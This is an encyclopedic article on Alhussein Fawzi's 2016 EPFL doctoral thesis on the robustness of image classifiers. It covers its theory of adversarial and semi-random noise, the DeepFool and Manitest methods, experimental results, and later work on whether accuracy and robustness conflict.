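# Alhussein Fawzi's EPFL thesis on robust image classification

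## The thesis, its common definition of robustness, and its recognition

*Robust image classification* is the doctoral thesis of Alhussein Fawzi, who defended it on 16 December 2016 at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Fawzi studied how large a perturbation must be to change the label that a classifier gives an image. A classifier is a function that assigns each image one of a fixed set of labels, such as "whale" or "turtle", and a perturbation is any change to the image before the classifier labels it. He considered the worst possible perturbation first, then noise that is wholly or mostly random, and finally variation that is common in photographs, such as a tilted object or a face partly behind a scarf.

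EPFL lists the thesis as no. 7258, at 151 pages. Fawzi wrote it in the signal processing laboratory LTS4, within the doctoral school in electrical engineering (EDEE), under the supervision of Pascal Frossard. Pierre Vandergheynst presided over the jury, whose other members were Frossard, François Fleuret, Joan Bruna and Nikos Paragios. In the abstract, Fawzi gives the order of the work and its main results in words. The definitions, proofs and measurements behind them are in the papers he published with Frossard and others, mostly before the defence. Formulas and numbers in those papers may not appear in the same form in the thesis.

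### The starting point

Fawzi began his doctorate just as deep neural networks were becoming the leading method for recognising images. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had presented such a network in 2012 for ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, and error rates fell quickly in the years after. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014), Christian Szegedy and six colleagues, including Joan Bruna, reported that very small changes to an image could make these accurate networks fail. In one of their examples, a network mistakes a school bus for an ostrich after a faint pattern is added to the photograph. Frossard (2017) includes this example in *Robustness of classifiers*, a talk at Google in Zurich a month after the thesis defence. Battista Biggio and colleagues had described related attacks on machine learning systems in 2013.

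The finding was a problem for anyone who wanted to use such classifiers in cars or medical imaging. It was also puzzling, because the same networks were fairly robust to random noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016), the conference paper behind the middle part of the thesis, starts from this contrast. A network could give an image the same label after visible random noise was added, yet a different label after an invisible change in the right direction. Determining how much the two cases differ, and whether anything lies between them, requires a measure of robustness that applies to both.

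### One definition, several kinds of perturbation

The most general statement of that measure is in Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, a review article for *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*. Let f be the classifier and x an image. Let R be the set of admissible perturbations, that is, the changes under study. For each r in R, let Tᵣ(x) be the image that results from applying r to x, and let ‖r‖ be the size of r in some chosen measure. Then

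r∗(x) = the r in R with the smallest ‖r‖ such that f(Tᵣ(x)) ≠ f(x).

The size of this smallest perturbation, ‖r∗(x)‖, is the pointwise robustness of f at x. It belongs to one classifier and one image. The global robustness ρ(f) is its average over the distribution μ from which the images come:

ρ(f) = E[‖r∗(x)‖], with x distributed according to μ.

The formula with a general operation Tᵣ comes from the article, which appeared in November 2017, eleven months after the defence. Fawzi describes the same cases in the thesis abstract without a formula. Part of the common form was in use by the time of the defence, since Frossard wrote adversarial, random and semi-random noise in his January talk as one minimisation under different constraints.

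The table gives the choices of R, Tᵣ and size that lead to each case.

| Case | Admissible perturbations R | Result Tᵣ(x) | Size ‖r‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | every vector in image space | x + r | an ℓp norm, often Euclidean length |
| Random | all multiples of one direction v, uniform on the unit sphere | x + r | Euclidean length |
| Semi-random | every vector in a random subspace S of dimension m | x + r | Euclidean length |
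| Geometric | a set of transformations, such as translations, rotations and changes of scale | x after the transformation | length of the shortest path through transformed versions of x |

In the first three rows, the perturbation is a list of numbers to add to the pixel values. An image with d pixel values is a point in a space of d dimensions; for a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784. In the adversarial case, the perturbation can point in any direction in that space. The name "adversarial" comes from the idea of an opponent who knows the classifier completely and wants to change the label it assigns while altering the image as little as possible. If ‖r‖ is Euclidean length, pointwise robustness is the distance from x to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches labels.

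For random noise, the direction v is chosen at random and only the size of the perturbation along it can vary. Producing such noise requires no knowledge of the classifier, which is why Fawzi and colleagues call robustness to it crucial. The measured robustness depends on the direction drawn, so results about random noise hold "with high probability" over the draw, not for every direction.

Semi-random noise, the new element, is the smallest label-changing perturbation within a randomly chosen subspace of dimension m, found with full knowledge of the classifier. The random case corresponds to m = 1, where the subspace is a line, and the adversarial case to m = d, where it is the whole image space. An unrestricted adversary can already use every vector in the subspace, so semi-random robustness is never smaller than adversarial robustness at the same image. The ratio between the two depends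 on m and on the curvature of the decision boundary, and is of the order of √(d/m) where the boundary is flat enough.

Rotations and translations need a different notion of size. Angles and pixel shifts have no common unit, and the same rotation can change one image a lot and another hardly at all. For example, a quarter turn changes a photograph of a bicycle but not one of a plain round plate. The article therefore measures the size of a transformation by how much it changes the image's appearance. All the transformed versions of x form a curved surface in image space, and ‖r‖ is the length of the shortest path along that surface from x to Tᵣ(x). The path follows the surface because a straight line between the two images would pass through blends of them, which are not rotated or shifted versions of x.

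The definition fits some parts of the thesis better than others. Fawzi and colleagues note that the goal in some works is to find a perturbation that is small enough, not the smallest one. One of their examples is the paper by Fawzi and Frossard on nuisances, which are variations such as occlusion or lighting that should not affect the label. The formula describes that part of the work only loosely. It does not cover universal perturbations at all, because there a single r has to change the labels of most images, whereas r∗(x) is specific to one image. Universal perturbations are not in the thesis abstract, although Frossard devoted the last part of his talk to them.

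The minimum in the definition is hard to compute for a deep network, because the condition f(Tᵣ(x)) ≠ f(x) involves the classifier itself and makes the problem nonconvex. In practice one settles for an approximate solution. Any perturbation that changes the label gives an upper limit on pointwise robustness, because the search may have missed a smaller one. A poor search thus makes a classifier look more robust than it is. This is why so much of the thesis went into algorithms, beginning with DeepFool for the adversarial case. To compare adversarial robustness across data sets whose images differ in scale, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard also divided each perturbation's length by the length of the image before taking the average.

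### Robustness and risk

Test error, the usual score for a classifier, estimates its risk, which is the probability that f(x) differs from the correct label y(x) for an image x drawn from the distribution μ. Robustness instead depends on the nearest image to x that the classifier labels differently. Its definition compares the classifier's labels for the original and perturbed images, without using the correct label, and the perturbed image need not be one that μ would ever produce.

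Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the gap with a toy problem. The images show a white stripe on black, vertical in class 1 and horizontal in class 2. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in class 1 and darker by a in class 2, too little for a person to notice. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly using this bias alone. If the stripe always covers the same number of pixels, the sum of all d pixel values is higher by da in class 1 and lower by da in class 2, so a threshold between the two totals classifies every image correctly and the risk is zero. Yet subtracting slightly more than a from each pixel of a class 1 image changes the classifier's label, and the Euclidean length of that perturbation is only about a√d.

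With 28 by 28 pixels and a = 0.001, the linear classifier's robustness, a√d, is only 0.028. Turning a stripe four pixels wide from vertical to horizontal means changing 192 pixels by about 1 each, a perturbation of length close to 14. A classifier that used the stripe's direction, with its decision boundary midway between the two patterns, would have a pointwise robustness of about 7, some 250 times that of the linear classifier. Its risk would also be zero, so both classifiers would score perfectly on any test set drawn from μ.

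The example also shows that choosing the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, as support vector machines do, does not guarantee robustness. The widest-margin linear classifier is still unstable here because a linear classifier can use only the bias. A margin is wide only relative to the family of classifiers under consideration, and the best member of a poor family may have very little robustness. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that deep networks also rely on "proxy concepts" of this sort instead of the features that people use. The toy problem makes that explanation understandable, but it is not evidence that real networks work this way.

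High robustness doesn't guarantee high accuracy either. A classifier that gives every image the same label has unlimited robustness, because no perturbation changes its answer, but it is wrong half the time on two equally common classes. Robustness and accuracy therefore have to be measured separately. In the theoretical half of the thesis's first part, Fawzi studied how much of one a classifier can have for a given amount of the other.

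### The parts and their papers

The abstract has three parts. Fawzi names no papers in it, but its subjects closely match those of five papers he published between 2015 and 2017.

The first part, on adversarial perturbations, presents an algorithm for estimating robustness to them and a theory of limits on robustness that hold for any learning method. The algorithm matches *DeepFool* (2016), by Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard. Moosavi-Dezfooli was a fellow doctoral student in the laboratory; EPFL's *Pascal Frossard* page lists both among Frossard's former students, Fawzi under 2016 and Moosavi-Dezfooli under 2019. The theory matches *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, which Fawzi wrote with Omar Fawzi of ENS Lyon and Frossard. The journal *Machine Learning* published it in August 2017, after the defence.

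The second part covers semi-random noise and is based on a 2016 conference paper that Fawzi and two co-authors had made public on 31 August of that year, less than four months before the defence. Here Fawzi gives bounds that depend on the curvature of the decision boundary. From these he concludes in the abstract that, in high dimensions, a classifier can withstand random noise even if it is extremely weak against adversarial perturbations, but that noise that is mostly random and only mildly adversarial is still enough to change the labels that the best networks assign.

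The third part covers geometric transformations and nuisances such as occlusion. Fawzi and Frossard alone wrote the two matching papers, *Manitest* (2015) on transformations and *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers* (2016). The thesis is therefore ordered by subject rather than date, since *Manitest* appeared at a conference a year before the other conference papers. *Adaptive data augmentation for image classification* (2016), by Fawzi, Horst Samulowitz, Deepak Turaga and Frossard, is on a related subject. In the thesis abstract, Fawzi mentions that adding transformed samples to the training set increases invariance, meaning that a classifier keeps the same label when an image is transformed. But he does not mention choosing those samples adaptively, so there is too little evidence to count the data augmentation paper as a chapter.

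### Recognition

IBM awarded Fawzi two PhD fellowships, for the academic years 2013–2014 and 2015–2016, according to a speaker biography published by the University of Edinburgh. EPFL announced one of them in a two-sentence notice, *IBM PhD Fellowship Award*. The fellowships recognized Fawzi rather than his thesis, and the first covered a year before any of the five papers had appeared.

Under the October 2017 rules in EPFL's *Doctoral Thesis Award in Electrical Engineering*, a jury generally picks one winner a year for the doctoral school's own thesis prize, a certificate and 3,000 Swiss francs. The school also gives distinctions to other very good theses (EPFL, *2025 EDEE Thesis Awards & Distinctions*). EPFL mentions neither the prize nor a distinction in its record of Fawzi's thesis. His best-known later honour, from Innovators Under 35, was for a different line of work, using a game-playing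 AI at Google DeepMind to discover faster algorithms (*Alhussein Fawzi*, 2023).

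## What the thesis proved about adversarial, random and semi-random noise

The thesis proves two theoretical results. The first is an upper limit on adversarial robustness that holds for whole families of classifiers. The second is a formula that converts adversarial robustness into robustness to random and semi-random noise.

### An upper limit on adversarial robustness

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, considered problems with two classes, labelled 1 and −1. The classifier computes a score f(x) for each image, and the sign of the score is the label. A score alone gives no information about distance, since multiplying f by 1,000 changes every score and leaves the decision boundary where it was. The authors therefore assume a link between the two. For some constants τ > 0 and 0 < γ ≤ 1, every image x in the range under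 study must satisfy

distance from x to the decision boundary ≤ τ |f(x)|ᵞ.

An image with a score near zero then has to lie near the boundary. Let p₁ and p₋₁ be the proportions of the two classes, E₁ and E₋₁ the averages over each class, R(f) the risk, and ‖f‖∞ the largest absolute score. The global robustness ρ(f) to adversarial perturbations then has the limit

ρ(f) ≤ 4¹⁻ᵞ τ (p₁E₁[f(x)] − p₋₁E₋₁[f(x)] + 2‖f‖∞R(f))ᵞ.

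When γ = 1, the proof is short. The assumption gives ρ(f) ≤ τE|f(x)|, so it is enough to bound the average absolute score. For a correctly classified image, |f(x)| equals the score times the true label. For a misclassified image, which occurs with probability R(f), |f(x)| exceeds that product by 2|f(x)|, which is at most 2‖f‖∞. The average of the product is p₁E₁[f(x)] − p₋₁E₋₁[f(x)], so E|f(x)| is at most this average plus 2‖f‖∞R(f). Multiplying by τ gives the bound on ρ(f). For smaller γ, averaging the powers introduces the factor 4¹⁻ᵞ.

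The inequality holds for every classifier f in the family that satisfies the assumption, however f is chosen. More data or a better training algorithm therefore cannot remove this limit on robustness. The only ways to raise it are to accept more errors or to change the family of classifiers.

### Distinguishability

The general limit depends on the scores of a particular classifier. For linear and quadratic classifiers, Fawzi and his co-authors replaced these scores with the distinguishability of the two classes, which depends only on the images.

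A linear classifier has the score f(x) = w·x + b, and the distance from x to its boundary is exactly |f(x)|/‖w‖. So τ = 1/‖w‖ and γ = 1. If the classes are equally common and no image is longer than M, the limit becomes

ρ(f) ≤ ½‖E₁[x] − E₋₁[x]‖ + 4M R(f),

with 2M in place of 4M if b = 0. Distinguishability here is the distance between the average image of one class and the average image of the other. In photographs this distance is often small, because objects appear in many positions and sizes and the averages blur into each other. An accurate linear classifier on such a task has to be fragile.

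A quadratic classifier has the score f(x) = xᵀAx, a weighted sum of products of pixel pairs. Its limit depends on C₁ and C₋₁, the matrices of average pixel products in each class:

ρ(f) ≤ 2√(½K‖C₁ − C₋₁‖∗ + 2KM²R(f)).

The nuclear norm ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and K limits how unequal in size the largest positive and negative eigenvalues of A can be. (The paper has M where it should have M², because the score grows with the square of an image's length. The error doesn't affect its experiments, where every image has length 1.) Two classes can have nearly identical average images but differ greatly in how their pixels vary together. In that case, a robust quadratic classifier may exist even if no accurate linear classifier is robust.

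The toy problem of striped images has this property. In the 2015 version, the line is one pixel wide and appears equally often in every position. Averaged over positions, vertical and horizontal lines give the same uniform grey, so the average images differ only by the brightness bias, which is 2a in each of the d pixels. Half the distance between the average images is a√d. No linear classifier with zero risk can be more robust than that, and the classifier that sums the brightness of all pixels reaches this limit. The limit rises quickly if the classifier makes errors. With 28 by 28 pixels and a = 0.001, a risk of 1 per cent raises it from 0.028 to 0.24, because M is about 5.3.

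For images of 2 by 2 pixels, Fawzi and colleagues give a quadratic classifier that uses the direction of the line. Its score is (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), where each bracket is the difference between two diagonally opposite pixels. The score is 1 for every vertical line and −1 for every horizontal one. Brightening all four pixels equally doesn't change the score, because the bias cancels in both brackets. The smallest perturbation that changes the label moves two pixels by ½ each and has length 1/√2, or about 0.71. With a bias of a = 0.05, the best accurate linear classifier has a robustness of 0.1. The upper limit for quadratic classifiers is about 2.2 in this case, which permits robustness but doesn't guarantee it.

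### From adversarial to random noise

The 2015 paper also showed that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to adversarial noise, by a factor of order √d. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended this result to semi-random noise and curved boundaries in 2016.

The linear case follows from a projection. The shortest way from x to the boundary runs along w and has length |f(x)|/‖w‖. Now confine the perturbation to a subspace S of dimension m. Only the part of w that lies in S, its projection Pw, can affect the score, so the shortest way within S has length |f(x)|/‖Pw‖. Dividing one length by the other removes the image from the calculation:

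semi-random robustness / adversarial robustness = ‖w‖/‖Pw‖.

The last step is to estimate ‖Pw‖/‖w‖, the fraction of a fixed vector's length that remains after projection onto a random m-dimensional subspace. The ratio has the same distribution if we instead fix the subspace and draw the vector at random, so we can take a random vector of length 1 and keep its first m coordinates. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each is 1/d on average, so the m squares we keep add up to about m/d. The ratio is therefore about √(m/d), and semi-random robustness is about √(d/m) times adversarial robustness.

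A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. The factor is about 388 for purely random noise (m = 1), 123 for m = 10, and 10 for m = 1,505, which is 1 per cent of d. An adversary confined to a random subspace with 1 per cent of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation ten times as long as an unrestricted adversary does. If the unrestricted perturbation is far too faint to see, one ten times as long may also be invisible.

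The precision of this estimate depends strongly on m. With 1,000 classes and m = 1,505, the constants in the theorem put the factor between 9.2 and 11 with a probability of at least 98 per cent. At m = 1, even for a single pair of classes, they put it between roughly 120 and 12,800 with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The range is so wide because a single random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary, and the noise must then be very large to reach it.

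### Curved boundaries and the test on deep networks

Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the formula needs a condition on how curved they are. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard measure curvature by fitting balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the point and stays within one class's region, and do the same on the other side. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere along the boundary. It is zero for a flat boundary. If r is the distance from the image to the boundary, the condition is

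κr ≤ (0.2/ζ₂)(m/d),

where ζ₂ is at least 1 and approaches 1 as m grows. When the condition holds for all the classes near the image, the √(d/m) law survives with slightly wider constants: 0.875 and 1.45 multiply the lower and upper limits of the linear case. Only boundaries between pairs of classes count, so the sharp corners where three classes meet do no harm.

The condition includes the ratio m/d because of the angle at which noise approaches the boundary. In the example with 150,528 dimensions, a typical random direction is 89.85 degrees away from the shortest route. Noise in that direction travels far before it crosses the boundary, and over that distance a curved boundary can bend out of reach. When m is 1 per cent of d, the smallest ball must have a radius of about 600 times the distance r. For purely random noise, the radius must be at least 750,000 times r, which is a very strong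 requirement.

To test the formula, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard measured both kinds of robustness on 1,000 images for each of four networks, with a new random subspace for every image. Two of the networks are small LeNets, one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and the other on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The other two, VGG-F and VGG-19, are larger networks for ImageNet. The table gives the measured factor divided by √(d/m), with its standard deviation, so a value of 1 means perfect agreement with the formula.

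| Subspace dimension | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F, ImageNet | VGG-19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = d/4 | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| m = d/16 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.02 ± 0.03 |
| m = d/36 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.02 ± 0.05 |
| m = d/64 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 |
| m = d/100 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

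The averages are never more than 10 per cent off. The spread is widest for MNIST, where the subspace has only about eight dimensions, a hundredth of the full 784. But the table stops at m = d/100, so it doesn't test the law for purely random noise.

Fawzi and his co-authors also tried a structured subspace that was only partly random. It had about 660 dimensions and consisted of combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in random positions and sizes. They found an imperceptible pattern of words in this subspace that made a network label a potflower as a pineapple.

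The measurements support the formula better than they support the curvature condition. Fawzi and his coauthors could not compute κ for a deep network, so they drew two-dimensional cross-sections of the boundaries. The boundaries looked nearly flat in these cross-sections, and their curvature there satisfied the condition for m as small as a thousandth of d. But κ depends on the most curved spot anywhere on the boundary, which a few cross-sections can easily miss. VGG-19 also uses rectified linear units, which give its boundaries sharp edges that make κ infinite, so strictly the theorem does not cover it. Since the formula still fits the measurements, the condition is sufficient but evidently not necessary.

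### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Neither result shows that deep networks must be fragile. The general upper limit applies to many of them, because its assumption about scores and distances holds with γ = 1 for piecewise linear functions. But nobody had calculated τ for a deep network, and if τ is large enough, the limit is too high to imply fragility. The √(d/m) law takes adversarial robustness as given and doesn't explain why it is low.

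The 2015 paper went further and attributed the fragility to classifiers that are not flexible enough for the task. Its experiments with support vector machines partly support this interpretation. On handwritten 4s and 5s, with images scaled to length 1, a linear machine had an error rate of 7 per cent and an average robustness of 0.08. The most flexible machine had an error rate of 0.5 per cent and a robustness of 0.32, so accuracy and robustness rose together. On photographs of aeroplanes and cars, the more flexible machines were more accurate than the linear one, but all of them remained fragile.

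The conflict that the thesis establishes therefore depends on the family of classifiers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued for a stronger conflict. They constructed a distribution in which one feature agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time and many others are each weakly correlated with it. Averaging the weak features gives an accuracy above 99 per cent, but an adversary can reverse them all by shifting each one slightly. On this distribution, a classifier from any family with a standard accuracy of at least 99 per cent has an accuracy of at most 19 per cent under attack, whereas a quadratic classifier avoids the conflict in the thesis's striped images. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from worst-case perturbed images, lowered standard accuracy on real data once the training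 set was large.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images are not like this distribution. They measured distance by the largest change to any single pixel value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the two closest images from different classes are 0.212 apart, while the usual perturbation in experiments is 0.031. Across four datasets, the smallest gap between classes was 3 to 36 times the usual perturbation, after they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images. They proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class makes no errors under any perturbation smaller than r. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes in their distribution overlap.

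The reply is convincing about what is possible for these datasets, but building the ideal classifier requires the whole of each class, and a training set is only a sample. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained still showed the conflict between accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8 per cent standard accuracy and zero under attack. Their most robust network reached 52.3 per cent under attack, but its standard accuracy was only 84.7 per cent. The loss was much smaller on photographs of house numbers, where one robust network reached 95.2 per cent standard accuracy, against 96.7 for ordinary training.

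Work from 2026 supports both points. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved that with a rich enough family of classifiers, robustness to perturbations of size ε reduces accuracy only by a limited amount. They measure accuracy by the geometric distance to the Bayes classifier, the most accurate one possible. This distance is at most of the order of √ε, or of ε if the Bayes classifier is regular enough. They contrast this result with the conflict between robustness and accuracy that earlier authors proved for simple families, which is the kind that Fawzi and his co-authors found for linear classifiers. In practice, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinarily trained ones, the newest robust models come closer to standard accuracy than early ones did, but the gap is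 still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

The conflict exists for some distributions and some families of classifiers, but there is no good evidence that it is inherent in recognising images. Anyone training a robust network on a hard dataset should still expect it.

### Whether linearity explains the fragility

The nearly flat cross-sections seem to fit an explanation that Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy had proposed: deep networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear functions. If a linear function takes an image with many pixels, tiny changes to every pixel, each in the direction that raises the score, add up to a large change in the score.

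Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with the number of pixels, so the relative effect stays the same. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, and the perturbations that fooled a linear classifier were just as visible as before. They also constructed a task on which a linear classifier is not fragile. Half of each image is noise and the rest is black in one class and white in the other, so changing the label requires turning the black half grey.

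Their example agrees with the 2015 limit. The average images are about 71 apart, so a linear classifier can have a robustness of up to 35. Linearity hurts robustness only when the average images are close together. The objection doesn't affect the √(d/m) law either, because the law compares two kinds of noise at the same d and doesn't imply that adversarial robustness falls as d grows.

Tanay and Griffin offered a different explanation. Images occupy only a thin region of image space, and a boundary can separate the classes accurately within that region while tilting so far that it passes close to every image. Tilting the boundary in a direction along which the images hardly vary barely reduces accuracy.

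In their 2017 review, Fawzi and colleagues responded to the linearity explanation by distinguishing a classifier's decision boundary from its score function. The boundary is the set of points where two classes have equal scores, and it can be flat even when the scores around it are highly nonlinear. For instance, multiplying a linear score by 1 + ‖x‖² gives a nonlinear function with the same flat boundary. They added that deep networks' boundaries are flat along most directions but bend sharply along a few, which later studies of curvature examined in detail.

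## What the thesis measured on real classifiers

DeepFool, the thesis's method for measuring adversarial robustness, treats the decision boundary around an image as a plane so that it can use the distance formula for linear classifiers. This relies on the boundary being nearly flat there. Fawzi and Frossard needed other methods for rotations, shifts and occlusions, which move or hide parts of an image.

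### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, which they presented at the CVPR conference in 2016, start from a linear classifier with two classes. Its score is f(x) = w·x + b, and the shortest perturbation that takes an image x₀ to the boundary is

r = −f(x₀) w / ‖w‖².

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, x₀ = (0.6, 0.7), and a classifier has w = (3, 4) and b = −3.6. The score is 1.8 + 2.8 − 3.6 = 1 and ‖w‖² is 25, so the perturbation r is (−0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.2. The new image, (0.48, 0.54), has a score of exactly zero. DeepFool lengthens the perturbation by 2 per cent to get the image across the boundary, so the score becomes −0.02 and the label changes.

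In a deep network, the gradient of the score at the current image replaces w. Because the boundary is not exactly a plane, the first step usually lands close to it but not on it. The algorithm then computes a new gradient and takes another step, repeating until the label changes. The perturbation is the sum of the steps. With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each of the other classes and steps towards the nearest. Fewer than three steps were usually enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this greedy procedure may miss the smallest perturbation.

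They compared DeepFool with two earlier methods on six networks. Szegedy and colleagues had searched for small perturbations by solving a series of optimisation problems, which is accurate but slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had proposed the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down. The table gives the perturbation's average length as a fraction of the image's length.

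| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Szegedy's method | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 | – | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 |

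DeepFool found slightly shorter perturbations than Szegedy's method and was much faster, taking 1.1 seconds per image for Network in Network instead of more than 50. The fast gradient sign method's perturbations were 3.5 to 25 times as long as DeepFool's, but that comparison favours DeepFool for two reasons. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one step size for all the images given to a network, large enough to make it mislabel 90 per cent of them, so many images received a longer perturbation than they needed. The fast gradient sign method is also better suited to a different measure of size, the largest change to any single pixel. By that measure, its perturbations were only 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

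The ImageNet images were about 370 times as long as the perturbations for CaffeNet and 530 times as long as those for GoogLeNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues rounded these ratios to 1,000 in their text, and Fawzi and colleagues rounded them to 100 in their 2017 review. In an image with pixel values around 128 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, perturbations of the measured lengths change a typical pixel by a quarter to a third of one step.

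More accurate networks were not consistently more robust. On MNIST, LeNet was both more accurate and more robust than the fully connected network, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the more accurate network in each pair was less robust.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then continued training the four smaller networks for five passes through the data, using only perturbed images. Training on DeepFool's perturbations raised robustness by about 50 per cent on MNIST and 40 per cent for Network in Network. Test error fell slightly in every case, for example from 11.5 to 11.2 per cent for Network in Network. Training on fast gradient sign perturbations raised test error in every case (to 21.2 per cent for Network in Network) and sometimes lowered robustness.

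Their explanation is that the fast gradient sign perturbations were too large and could turn one digit into another. To test this, they doubled and tripled the length of DeepFool's perturbations before training, and the gain in robustness shrank or disappeared. The experiment supports their explanation, but the gains from retraining were small in absolute terms, since a 40 per cent increase takes Network in Network's robustness from 0.023 to only about 0.032.

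### Manitest

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, measured how far an image can be shifted, rotated or rescaled before its label changes. They measured the size of a transformation by path length because the Euclidean distance between the original and transformed images can stop growing as the transformation gets larger. For example, when a white shape on a black background no longer overlaps its old position, the distance is √2 times the image's Euclidean norm, and it stays there however much further the shape moves or turns.

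Path length keeps growing. If the transformation changes gradually from none at time 0 to its final value at time 1, and I(t) is the image at time t, the length of the path is

L = ∫ ‖dI/dt‖ dt, from t = 0 to t = 1.

The length of a path is the sum of the small changes in the image's appearance along it. Manitest looks for the shortest path to a transformed image with a different label, and divides its length by the length (norm) of the original image. A score of 1.5 means that this path is one and a half times as long as the original image's norm.

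To find the path, Fawzi and Frossard searched a grid of possible transformations, with steps of half a pixel for shifts, 9 degrees for rotations and 0.1 for scale. The Fast Marching algorithm starts at the untransformed image and visits the grid points in order of distance from it. It resembles Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, except that a path can also cut between grid points. At each point, Manitest applies the transformation and checks the label. It can stop at the first change because any point it hasn't visited is at least as far away.

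The method needs only the classifier's labels, so it works for any classifier. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters, which limits the method to about six parameters. ManiFool, a later method, avoids the grid. The distances are approximate because a closer transformation may lie between grid points, and because Fast Marching is not guaranteed to be accurate when the image changes much faster in one direction of the grid than in another.

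On MNIST, Fawzi and Frossard compared two support vector machines, a convolutional network with two hidden layers, and a scattering classifier, which uses fixed filters designed to respond only weakly to small deformations.

| | Linear SVM | Flexible SVM | Convolutional network | Scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Shifts | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Rotation and scale | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
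| All three combined | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The convolutional network and the scattering classifier have almost the same test error, but the scattering classifier withstands clearly larger shifts. Every score is lowest when all three kinds of change are allowed, because with more transformations to choose from, a smaller one can cause an error.

Fawzi and Frossard added transformed digits to the training set, shifting them by up to 3 pixels, rotating them by up to about 11 degrees and rescaling them by up to 30 per cent. With enough of these, the flexible support vector machine improved its combined score by around 50 per cent. It scored better than the convolutional network, which had trained only on the original digits, and came close to the scattering classifier. A classifier with no built-in invariance can therefore learn much of it from examples, at least for the kinds of change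 the examples contain.

The thesis compares three networks trained on CIFAR-10, with one, two and three hidden layers and test errors of 35.6, 25.0 and 22.7 per cent. Invariance to all the transformations increased with each layer, and it rose strongly from two layers to three although the error fell by only 2.3 percentage points. Fawzi lists the effect of depth among the thesis's results, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because each new layer also added a pooling operation, which summarises neighbouring values and makes a network less sensitive to small shifts. Even the three-layer network was fragile, since for images with average or lower invariance scores, the transformed image that changed the label was hardly distinguishable from the original.

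### Sampling harmful nuisances

Manitest finds the nearest failure, which may be a very unusual combination of changes. In *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, Fawzi and Frossard (2016) instead measured how well a classifier performs under likely changes. They assign a probability to each change, or nuisance, so that a small occlusion can be more likely than a large one. They then draw nuisances at random, apply them to an image, and average the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Averaging this result over many images gives the global score, which lies between 0 and 1.

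This score describes a classifier's typical behaviour rather than the smallest change that makes it fail, so the common definition only partly covers it. It also differs from an error rate, since a score of 0.6 can come from a classifier that always gives the correct label a confidence of 0.6, and so makes no mistakes, or from one that is always fully confident but wrong in 40 per cent of cases.

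On MNIST, Fawzi and Frossard drew random affine transformations, which combine shifts, rotations, stretching and slanting. The table gives the results for a network with one hidden layer.

| Version of the network | Test error | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
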